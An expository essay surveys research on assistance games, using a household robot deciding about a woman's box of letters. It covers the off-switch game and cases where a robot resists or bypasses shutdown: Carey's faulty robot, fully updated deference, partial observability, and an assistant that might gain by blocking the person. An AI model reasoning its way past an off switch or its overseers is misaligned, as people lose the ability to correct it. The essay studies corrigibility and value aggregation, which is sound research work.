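The robot has so far treated Ana as a source of evidence. But she knows it is watching and can choose what to show it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition of a model that covers both of them, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of

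- the situations the world can be in, and a rule for how actions change them
- the actions open to the person and those open to the robot
- a set of possible reward functions, of which only the person knows the true one
- starting probabilities for the situation and the reward function, which both players know
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

In every round, both players see the situation, s, then act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The person's and the robot's actions are a_H and a_R, and θ is whatever the robot doesn't know about the reward function. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

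Because the robot and the person share a reward, the robot doesn't adopt the person's wants as its own. If it learns that Ana wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee rather than want coffee itself. The shared reward also gives Ana a reason to teach the robot. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this isn't always their best choice.

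In their example, an office needs paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, in any mix, while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw two staples and assumed she was working alone would think she might care only about staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth 0.02 less, but a robot that infers she values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the same way, Ana might spend a minute writing "Grandma" on a box that she would recognise without a label.

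The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on this model, built a general proposal for AI on it in his book *Human Compatible*. Quanta Magazine gives its three principles, which amount to the following:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

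The first and third principles are subject to the problems of estimating preferences from behaviour, including the difficulty of distinguishing a person's wants from her mistakes. The second has an unexpected consequence for safety.

### Why an unsure robot would accept being switched off

Suppose Ana reaches for the robot's off switch while it is carrying the box to the door. A robot whose only aim was a clear floor would have a reason to stop her, because it couldn't clear anything while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot unsure of what she wants has a reason to let her turn it off.

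The robot in this game can act at once, in a way that bypasses the person. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch it off. Let U be the action's value to her, which the robot doesn't know. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. If she is rational, she lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting gives her whichever is larger, U or 0. On average this cannot be worse than either of the other choices:

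E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is strictly better if U could be positive or negative. In Russell's example, a robot thinks of booking an expensive hotel room whose value to the guest could be anywhere from −40 to +60. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking it at once is worth 10 on average. Letting her decide is worth 18, because she turns down all the cases in which she would have lost.

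This is the same calculation as for Ana's box, except that asking has no downside and the answer is always right. It works only if her decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting and would have no reason to leave the switch within reach.

How often people choose wrongly also matters. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child a big red off switch. Ana's box shows how a fallible person changes the robot's reasons.

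| P(K) | Act at once | Let Ana decide, if she is always right | Let Ana decide, if she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | −55.9 | +2.1 | −3.9 |
| 0.001 | +4.9 | +5.0 | +4.5 |

In the first row, a robot that expects her to be wrong 10% of the time would rather leave the box alone than let her approve throwing it out. In the second, the robot is so sure she wants the space that it expects to do better by throwing the box out without giving her the chance to object. A robot therefore has a strong incentive to defer only when it is quite unsure and the person is quite reliable.

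In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as unsure as its evidence justified. Deliberately making it very unsure made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The argument assumes that the possibilities the robot considers include the truth about Ana, and that it assigns them sound probabilities. People want an off switch mainly for cases where an assumption like these fails.

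*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a small game. A risky action brings the person either +2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one brings +1. In 10% of cases, the robot's program has a minus sign in the wrong place, so it calculates +2 or +54 for the risky action. Both are better than +1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, and half the time she loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than she could gain from the game, so she would be better off without the robot.

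An instruction to shut down does not help, because the faulty robot treats it as evidence about θ and can learn from it only which of two good results to expect. If the programmers instead make the robot shut down on command without weighing anything up, the person can gain 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the robot can avoid situations in which she can give that command. Carey concludes that a robot needs a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong, and that the robot must have no reason to remove or avoid it.

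A less dramatic error has the same effect. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys a person less than it should when its model leaves out features she cares about. A robot that considers floor space but not keepsakes, for example, can't make sense of Ana's refusals, so it puts them down to carelessness. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient. The paper also argues against blind obedience, because a robot with a good model of a person can serve her better than it would by following her imperfect orders.

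Another objection is that the robot defers because it could learn something from Ana's decision, so once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. This would do no harm if the robot had learned the truth, but a robot with a wrong set of hypotheses also runs out of things to learn. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and unsure only about the colour. Similarly, a robot that was certain the letters should be thrown out might ask Ana only whether they belong with the paper or the general waste.

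*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, tests how far the off-switch result holds in more realistic games and finds that much depends on the details ("corrigible" describes an AI that lets people correct it). If the game has many rounds and the person says "shut down" to one proposal, the robot may stay on, because it could still have a better idea in the next round. Giving her a third reply, "wait", restores the result, since she can then reject a proposal without ending the game. The result fails again if she makes mistakes or if answering questions is a burden to her. People would not want a robot that asked before touching every cushion, even though it would be completely corrigible.

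The essay also offers a partial defence, arguing that any method fails if somebody implements it wrongly and that the robots in its examples mostly failed in mild ways. They paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the proposal the person had rejected. This is reassuring for games in which the robot's model is roughly right, but it doesn't address Carey's example, in which the robot does exactly what the person has forbidden.

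A home robot can combine uncertainty about what Ana wants with an off switch. The uncertainty gives it a reason to check with her before she notices a problem, which a switch can't do. A switch that simply cuts the motors protects her when the robot is certain but wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal reason to want both. It treats keeping the off switch working as a separate objective from doing the task, and proves that obeying corrections and being beneficial overall are logically independent, since a robot that always stops when told may already have done harm, and one that does good on average may not stop.

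Private information causes another problem, even when Ana makes no mistakes. Suppose the robot has looked into the box and she hasn't. She lets it throw the box out because that is reasonable given what she knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that in such cases a robot can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. Telling Ana what is in the box would surely solve the problem here, but the paper also shows that in some games, giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to defer.

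### An assistance game with very many goals

For years, assistance games were mostly a way of thinking about these problems, because computing good strategies for them was too hard. The robot has to plan for every possible reward function and for everything it might learn about them later. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made the computation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows the reward function. But games with more than about ten possible goals were still too hard to solve.

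*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that hasn't seen the plan tries to help. Whenever either of them places or removes a block, the score rises by 1 if the change is correct and falls by 1 if it is wrong.

An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning ended up doing almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where blocks belonged were wrong and lost it points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

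AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network estimates which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to search through possible futures, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through moves.

The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant, and they compared eight. Two planned how to reach the goal, and one of these was approximately noisily rational. Three imitated recordings of five people. The other three used a method called piKL, which combines imitation with planning. The table compares four of the eight with real people.

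| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people's actions | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational planner | 12.2 | 99% |
| Planner based on AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational planner, which assumes that people act rationally apart from some random errors, was by far the worst at predicting what people did, and it built much faster than they do. This matters well beyond Minecraft because many methods for inferring what people want make the same assumption. Adding data on how people behaved made the model far more realistic, but this required recordings of people doing this particular task.

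With an imitation-based simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house. The share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%, and the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200. In a study with real people, each participant built the same house alone and with three different assistants, and rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale.

| Assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
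| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others itself. Nobody had programmed that response, which follows from treating a correction as evidence about the goal.

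When an assistant helps build a Minecraft house, the penalty for a wrong block is only one point and anyone can break the block again, so the best assistant guesses fairly freely. If a mistake with one of the blocks had lost 100 points, the assistant would have had to learn when to leave things alone.

### What theory guarantees

Two papers from July 2026 prove results about assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many short rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The two have to develop a kind of code so that the assistant learns what each action means.

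The paper measures success by regret, which is how far the pair's total reward falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is 63% (exactly, 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can learn to match a higher share unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. Over T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the pair agree beforehand on how to interpret sequences of the person's actions, regret grows like T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate.

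In both cases, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds at the first rate and 4 times as many at the second. This is progress on a problem that had no such guarantees, but the conditions are demanding. Both the person and the assistant have to follow the paper's learning algorithm, and the assistant has to see the reward after every round. The preferences may change, but not in response to what the assistant does. The shortfall in any one round is also capped at 1, so losing the letters would count about as much as bringing the wrong drink.

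In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) ask how much a robot can learn from a single action. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a two-block tower. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot thinks the first shape has a probability of 0.2, and the person, who does want it, puts a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reasons that she would certainly do this for the first shape, and would do it half the time for the second. Its probability for the first shape becomes

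0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

This is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started on top, it would have put its block at the side and made the same shape. Whenever the robot starts below one third, no move she makes in that turn will get her the shape she wants, however rational it thinks she is.

The paper's method adds one more step of reasoning. A person who wanted the second shape and knew how the robot would interpret her would have put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt. If she puts it at the side, the robot's probability for the first shape therefore rises to nearly 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this extra step gives the best possible pair of strategies when each goal has its own action that signals it without disadvantaging the person. The method is also quick to compute.

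The proof assumes that people are close to perfectly rational and choose their actions with the robot's inferences in mind. Earlier critics had warned that such a robot will misread anyone who isn't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That is a good reply for blocks, where a person can react to a misreading in the next turn, but with the box, one misreading may be enough to lose it. If Ana puts it by the front door only to sweep behind the shelf, a robot that treats every movement as a message to itself could become certain that she wants the box gone.

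## When people or values conflict

Even if a robot understood Ana perfectly, she could want two things it can't fully give her at once. Suppose that since hurting her back, she has wanted someone to notice immediately if she falls in the bathroom, but she also wants nobody to see her there. One evening the robot hears a thud behind the closed door. If it goes in to protect her safety, it intrudes on her privacy.

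Ana can tell the robot which of the two to put first. The robot then has to act on her answer, even if the model that plans its actions tends to favour the other. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested whether such models can do this. Their benchmark, RobotValues, contains 8,707 household scenes, each with a picture from the robot's point of view, a description of its task, and several possible next actions that favour different values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. In another, a robot is clearing a storage area for new shelves when it finds the owner absorbed in mementos from an open box.

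Language models wrote the scenes, starting from the details of real people in 64 countries who had answered a survey about values. For each scene, a model proposed 17 actions and wrote how the people affected might react to each. A model then used these reactions to name the value each action favoured, and an image generator drew the scene. Automatic filters and one researcher's final check of the images removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

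Han and colleagues gave the scenes to ten vision-language models used in robotics. When the models could choose freely, they tended to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) and more often passed over privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first.

| Value the model was told to put first | Correct choices, across the ten models | Expected from guessing |
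|---|---|---|
| The one its free choice had favoured | 65–80% | about 35% |
| A different one | 13–25% | about 20% |

The models seem to have stuck largely to their defaults. They were not simply guessing, or they would have done much worse in the first row. A robot with one of these models might well walk in on Ana after she had told it to put her privacy first. The models failed partly because they didn't always recognise which value an action favoured. Even when they did, they followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

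Fine-tuning one model on 70% of the scenes raised its accuracy on conflicting instructions in new scenes from 18% to 78%, though the new scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes. On a separate test of values that did not involve robots, the model improved only from 48% to 53.5%.

All ten were small open models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may follow such instructions much better. Machines generated both the scenes and the value labels, so a choice counts as "correct" if it matches a language model's label for what the action favours. The researchers checked samples of the automatic filters' decisions against their own and mostly agreed, but none of the conflicts came from real households.

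The benchmark also tests only whether a robot follows an order of priority, and Ana's order may depend on the situation. She might want the robot to call through the door first and come in only if she doesn't answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) suggests a more flexible method that treats principles as voters. A system would learn to rate each option by safety alone and by privacy alone, and separately learn how to combine the ratings. People would teach it by explaining their choices in terms of a fixed list of principles.

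When Ana's own values conflict, a robot can weigh them against each other because she can check the result. If she gives up some privacy for safety, she experiences both the loss and the gain, so her choices can show what the exchange is worth to her. But if her son gets space for his desk and she loses her letters, nobody experiences both.

### Three people and one box

Suppose the robot asks everyone who uses the storage room about the box. Ana's son wants the space for his desk. A carer, who comes on weekdays to help Ana with her back, worries that she will trip. Each of them scores three options from 0 to 10.

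| | Throw it out | Move it to the cellar | Keep it where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Her son | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Her carer | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to a robot that serves several people, and give two standard rules for combining what they want. If R₁ to Rₙ are the rewards of the n people, the robot can maximise

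R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ  or  min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

The first rule picks the option with the highest total, so the robot throws the box out. The second picks the option in which the worst-off person does best, so the robot moves the box.

A third rule lets Ana veto the loss of her own things, however much others would gain. The robot then picks the remaining option with the highest total, and again moves the box. The second and third rules agree here partly by luck. If the son had scored the cellar 1, moving the box would total 11 and keeping it 12. The robot would then keep the box under the veto rule but still move it under the worst-off rule.

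All three rules use the same nine numbers. Observing the household for longer could make those numbers more accurate, but it wouldn't tell the robot whether a desk for the son can justify the loss of his mother's letters. That is a moral question, and whoever picks the rule answers it. The robot could ask the family which rule they prefer, but if they disagreed, it would need another rule to combine their answers.

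The scores are also less reliable than they look, because a point may not mean the same thing to everybody. If each of Ana's points stands for twice as much as anyone else's, doubling her scores changes the totals to 19, 21 and 22, and the robot keeps the box. Or Ana may use 0 for a disappointment that the others would score as 5. Adding 5 to all her scores doesn't affect which total is highest, but the lowest scores become 5, 3 and 0, so under the worst-off rule the robot now throws the box out.

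The robot can't tell from behaviour alone whether Ana cares more than her son or only chooses more consistently, so it has to assume something about how to compare the strength of their preferences. If it scores outcomes for each person from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, which is a natural choice and seems fair, the worst thing that could happen to the carer counts as much as the worst thing that could happen to Ana.

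### Voting, and rewards that vote in secret

The robot could avoid comparing scores by using only the order in which each person ranks the options. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a voting method for three or more options always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options without regard to how people rank a third, then one person's preferences must decide every result. A method that avoids this has to give up one of the three conditions, and Conitzer and colleagues report that in practice methods usually give up the last.

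That leaves many reasonable methods, which can give different results. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank options A, B and C. Four choose the order ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second | C, with 25 points |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places, then compare the other two | A, by 12 votes to 11 |
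| Ranked pairs | Compare the options in pairs, and if the results go round in a circle, ignore the narrowest win | B |

In Ana's home, these methods would all result in throwing the box out, because her son and her carer both rank that option first and outvote her.

A robot can end up using a voting rule that nobody chose. Developers often train language models by asking many people which of two answers is better and fitting a single reward function to all their replies. They usually assume noisily rational choice, which for two options is called the Bradley–Terry model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, presents a proof that with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function, the fitted function ranks options exactly as a Borda count would. An option's Borda score here is the chance that a random person prefers it to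 a randomly drawn alternative.

Under the best-fitting reward function, each option's predicted rate of winning comparisons, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual rate. Raising an option's reward raises its predicted rate, so an option that wins more often must have a higher reward.

If the robot pooled the household's comparisons in this way, throwing the box out would win two thirds of its comparisons, moving it half and keeping it one third. The robot would learn that throwing it out is best and treat Ana's answers as errors by a person who mostly wants the box gone. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda counts tend to favour compromises over divisive options, but here the compromise of moving the box loses because two people outnumber one.

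Borda counts also depend on how the options are divided. Suppose the robot replaces "move it" with three places, the cellar, the wardrobe and the space under Ana's bed, and everyone prefers them in that order. With five options, a first place is worth four points and a last place none. Throwing the box out gets 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 points, while the cellar gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues expect this to be a common problem with language models, which can easily produce many versions of the same answer.

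### Reasons to exaggerate

In an assistance game with one person, Ana has no reason to mislead the robot, because they want the same thing. Once the robot also serves her son and her carer, each of them can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ana likes the living room at 22 degrees, and the other two set the thermostat to 19. A robot that learns the average setting will choose 20. If Ana works this out, she can set the thermostat to 28, which brings the average to 22.

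Fickinger and colleagues show that people can also use exaggeration to manipulate methods that infer a reward function by matching the average features of everyone's behaviour. Calculating the most effective exaggeration takes little computing time, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, roughly speaking, any method gives somebody a reason to misreport their preferences in some situation, unless it puts one person in charge or allows only two outcomes.

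Some rules resist particular kinds of exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a chatbot's answer. Two give it 6 and the third thinks it deserves 3, so the average is 5 if everyone reports honestly. If the third reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what that person wanted. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way. But the median would not help Ana, because her household's median scores are 9 for throwing the box out, 4 for moving it and 2 for keeping it. The median doesn't reflect how extreme her score is, even though she reported it honestly. The veto would protect her, but she could abuse it by calling everything in the room a keepsake.

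Another defence is to learn from actions that affect the person who takes them. To push the average up to 22 degrees, Ana has to sit in a room at 28 degrees while the robot is learning. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if people care enough about the direct results of their own actions relative to what the robot will do later, everyone does best by acting honestly, whatever rule the robot uses. A weaker effect remains when they care less. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of cases where a voter can gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth if each voter also gets some direct benefit from the option they vote for.

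This is a reason to give weight to what people did before anyone was assessing what mattered to them. Ana took the box with her through two moves, long before she had a robot. Her son can say that the desk matters enormously to him, but he would be more convincing if he had already tried to clear a space for it.

### Who the robot serves

The table had three rows because the robot asked three people. The robot could have left out the carer, who doesn't live there, or added Ana's brother, who pays its monthly subscription. Conitzer and colleagues start by considering everyone the system affects. They also question whether everyone's opinion should count equally, as in an election, since some people know more than others and some only repeat what someone else thinks.

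I expect few people would defend giving everyone an equal vote on the box. The letters belong to Ana, and the robot shouldn't throw them out just because someone else agrees with her son. Who owns the robot doesn't matter much either. Ana's brother can decide whether to keep paying for it, and Ana can decide whether it works on Sundays, but neither has the right to make it throw out a guest's coat. The carer has a strong claim to be heard about the box as a tripping hazard, but a weak claim about what happens to its contents. A robot therefore needs to record who owns what, and who may decide about what, separately from its estimate of how much each person cares.

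People without expertise in robotics seem to want something simpler. Abbo and Belpaeme (2023), in *Users’ Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, asked 17 young people from northern Italy to design home robots and say whom the robots should obey when orders conflicted. Nine of the 12 designs had an owner or administrator. Four let other people give certain orders, and two expected the robot to work out the family hierarchy. Two had the robot freeze. Having an administrator makes it clear who is responsible, but if the administrator is Ana's brother, the robot can still obey the wrong person.

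One participant suggested that the robot should ask for reasons when instructions conflict. For example, if one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to, it could ask why and learn that the second person wants another glass of water. It could then clear everything except the glass.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, turned reasoning of this kind into a calculation. Every option and every reason starts with a base score b between 0 and 1. Reasons can support or attack an option or another reason. For each item, E is the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, and

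strength = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

strength = b − b × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

Suppose throwing the box out has a base score of 0.5. The son's need for a desk (0.8) and the carer's fear of a fall (0.7) support it, and the fact that nobody can replace the letters (0.9) attacks it. E is 0.6, and the option's strength is 0.63. Then the robot measures the room and finds that the box would fit on a high shelf, out of the way. This observation attacks the first two reasons with a strength of 1, which halves them to 0.4 and 0.35. E falls to −0.15, and the option's strength to 0.49.

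A robot using this method can explain its choices and update them without new training, which is useful in a home where circumstances change. Civit and colleagues demonstrated the method on one scenario, in which a carer and the person in their care want different things from a robot during a health assessment. They haven't shown that real families would accept the results. Somebody also has to set the base scores, which still requires deciding how much each person's reasons should count.

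Asking for reasons may help most by revealing better options. The son wanted somewhere to put a desk, not to have the letters destroyed, so he might score the high shelf at 9. The household can also avoid some conflicts by making some decisions separately. Conitzer and colleagues point out that friends who can't agree on a restaurant may do better to split up. Ana's son can have his room arranged as he likes, and the robot needs a common answer only for the rooms they share.

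### Speaking for somebody else

Some people can't give the robot a score. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and animals, who need someone to represent them. Ana could also need a representative if she were unconscious in hospital when the room had to be emptied for repairs. The robot would probably ask her sister what Ana would want.

When a patient can't make decisions and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative, called a surrogate, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68%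 of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin.

Agreement between surrogates and patients varies widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. It is also unclear whether talking about the subject beforehand helps. The 2006 review found no benefit overall, but the dementia review includes two small studies that did. In one of them, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted better than those who didn't. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, so talking may raise their confidence more than their accuracy.

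Nobody seems to have measured how well people predict one another's feelings about keepsakes. But suppose Ana's sister is also right 68% of the time, and the robot's P(K), its probability that the keepsakes matter more to Ana than the space, is 0.58. If the sister says that Ana would want the box gone,

P(K | sister) = 0.58 × 0.32 / (0.58 × 0.32 + 0.42 × 0.68) ≈ 0.39

With the figures used earlier, throwing the box out is better than leaving it only if P(K) is below 4.8%. Five relatives would have to say the same thing, with independent errors, to bring P(K) that low. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because the family has told the same stories about Ana for years. The sister's opinion can help the robot choose between the cellar and the shelf, but it isn't enough to justify destroying anything.

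Surrogates also have wishes of their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Some of their mistakes about what their partner wants may come from being more or less willing to take risks than their partner. If Ana's sister throws out everything she hasn't used for a year, the robot should allow for this habit when she describes what Ana would want.

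### Software that predicts what a person would want

Because relatives often misjudge what patients want, some ethicists have proposed using software to help. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a very crude rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%.

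Later work has used more information about each person. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained programs on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three versions of the program did better than the people's own partners, but the best accuracy was still only 70.6%, and the programs covered a single yes-or-no question.

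Critics object that a decision based on what similar people want doesn't respect the individual, even if the decision is right. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "P4", a language model fine-tuned on a person's own data, such as emails, health records and interview answers. For Ana, a similar system might use years of messages to her sister to predict what she would say about the letters.

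Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a system fails whether or not the person wrote anything relevant. If Ana once wrote that she could never part with her grandmother's letters, her family can read the message, see its date and tell whether she was joking. Fine-tuning discards that context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a fluent answer, probably based on what people in general say, and may give it in her style. Marchegiani instead proposes software that searches a person's records and shows the relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and against a decision.

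Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer many objections, including doubts about accuracy and privacy. They suggest that people could consent in advance to the use of their data and that the model could run on a local computer. They want the P4 to advise surrogates, not replace them. They compare it with the relatives who decide now, who are often wrong too, and think only tests can show which does better. Testing is difficult because a patient who can't communicate can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have changed.

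Marchegiani's argument is strongest when there is one clear statement to find. But evidence about people is often scattered. Ana may never have mentioned the letters, yet she kept her grandmother's mug, paid to have an old photograph restored and was upset when a cousin sold some family furniture. None of these facts is conclusive, but together they may be quite informative. A prediction can combine them, whereas a list of quotations leaves that to the reader. The robot could give Ana's sister both its estimate and the evidence behind it, so that she can see whether it has misunderstood something. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an old email as the reason for its prediction, so the two proposals may be more similar than they sound.

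People may care about more than accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision gets made or who makes it. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using software that predicts patients' preferences, but many thought surrogates should decide how to use it. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care. Ana might likewise prefer her sister to decide about the letters even if the robot would guess better, and the robot can ask Ana about this while she is well. It could also ask her whose word to take on which matters.

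Ana might not choose her son to speak for her. If he tells the robot that she doesn't care about the old box, that is evidence about her, but he also wants the space. The table already has a row for his wish, so if the robot lowers Ana's score on his word alone, it counts that wish twice.

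## Testing the estimate as people and robot affect each other

Before the robot acts on its estimate of what matters to Ana, someone should test the estimate. The test has to show that the robot can predict choices of hers it has not seen, that its actions leave her better off than she would be without the robot, and that she still approves later, once she knows what it did and how it turned out.

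Prediction is the easiest of these to measure, and many experiments measure nothing else. But a robot can predict Ana well without helping her. If she eats biscuits whenever they are on the counter, a robot that puts them there every evening will correctly predict that she eats them, though she may wish it would stop. In the maze experiments of Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, the program that best predicted people's moves had learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

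Social media is a large-scale example. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten posts this algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the newest posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, but users told the researchers that they did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers instead built a feed from the posts users said they valued, it contained less anger but possibly more posts that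 agreed with the users' own views.

A person can also be better off without approving of what the robot did. A robot might save Ana a weekend by sorting her son's old drawings well, but she might have wanted to sort them herself.

### Comparing with a day without the robot

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, define "better off" in a way that researchers can measure. In their model, a person pursues goals such as making breakfast or watering the plants. Each completed goal has a value that depends on the circumstances, so a meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. Each action costs effort. The robot's contribution is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

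benefit = (value with robot − value without) − (effort with robot − effort without)

The robot can help by taking over work that Ana would have done anyway, by doing something she would never have got round to, or by freeing her time for something else. It does harm when she has to undo what it did or work around it.

Patel and Chernova are mainly interested in robots that act without being told the goal. Researchers had usually tested such robots by replaying recordings of what a person did and checking whether the robot's moves matched what the person did next. This test assumes that the robot's moves don't change the state of the home or the person's plans.

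If a robot in a real home puts a bowl in the wrong cupboard, it then faces a kitchen unlike any in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Suppose a robot starts out wrong on 10% of its moves, and every mistake adds 5 percentage points to its error rate. After 18 mistakes it is wrong every time, and by Patel and Chernova's formula there is a 95% chance that it reaches that point within about 435 moves. It is pessimistic to assume that the effects of mistakes never wear off, because people put things back and robots retrain, so the formula is more useful for illustrating the danger than for forecasting it.

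Good help also changes what people do. In the paper's example, a busy person always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette. A robot that has learned only from the old breakfasts won't fetch the vegetables.

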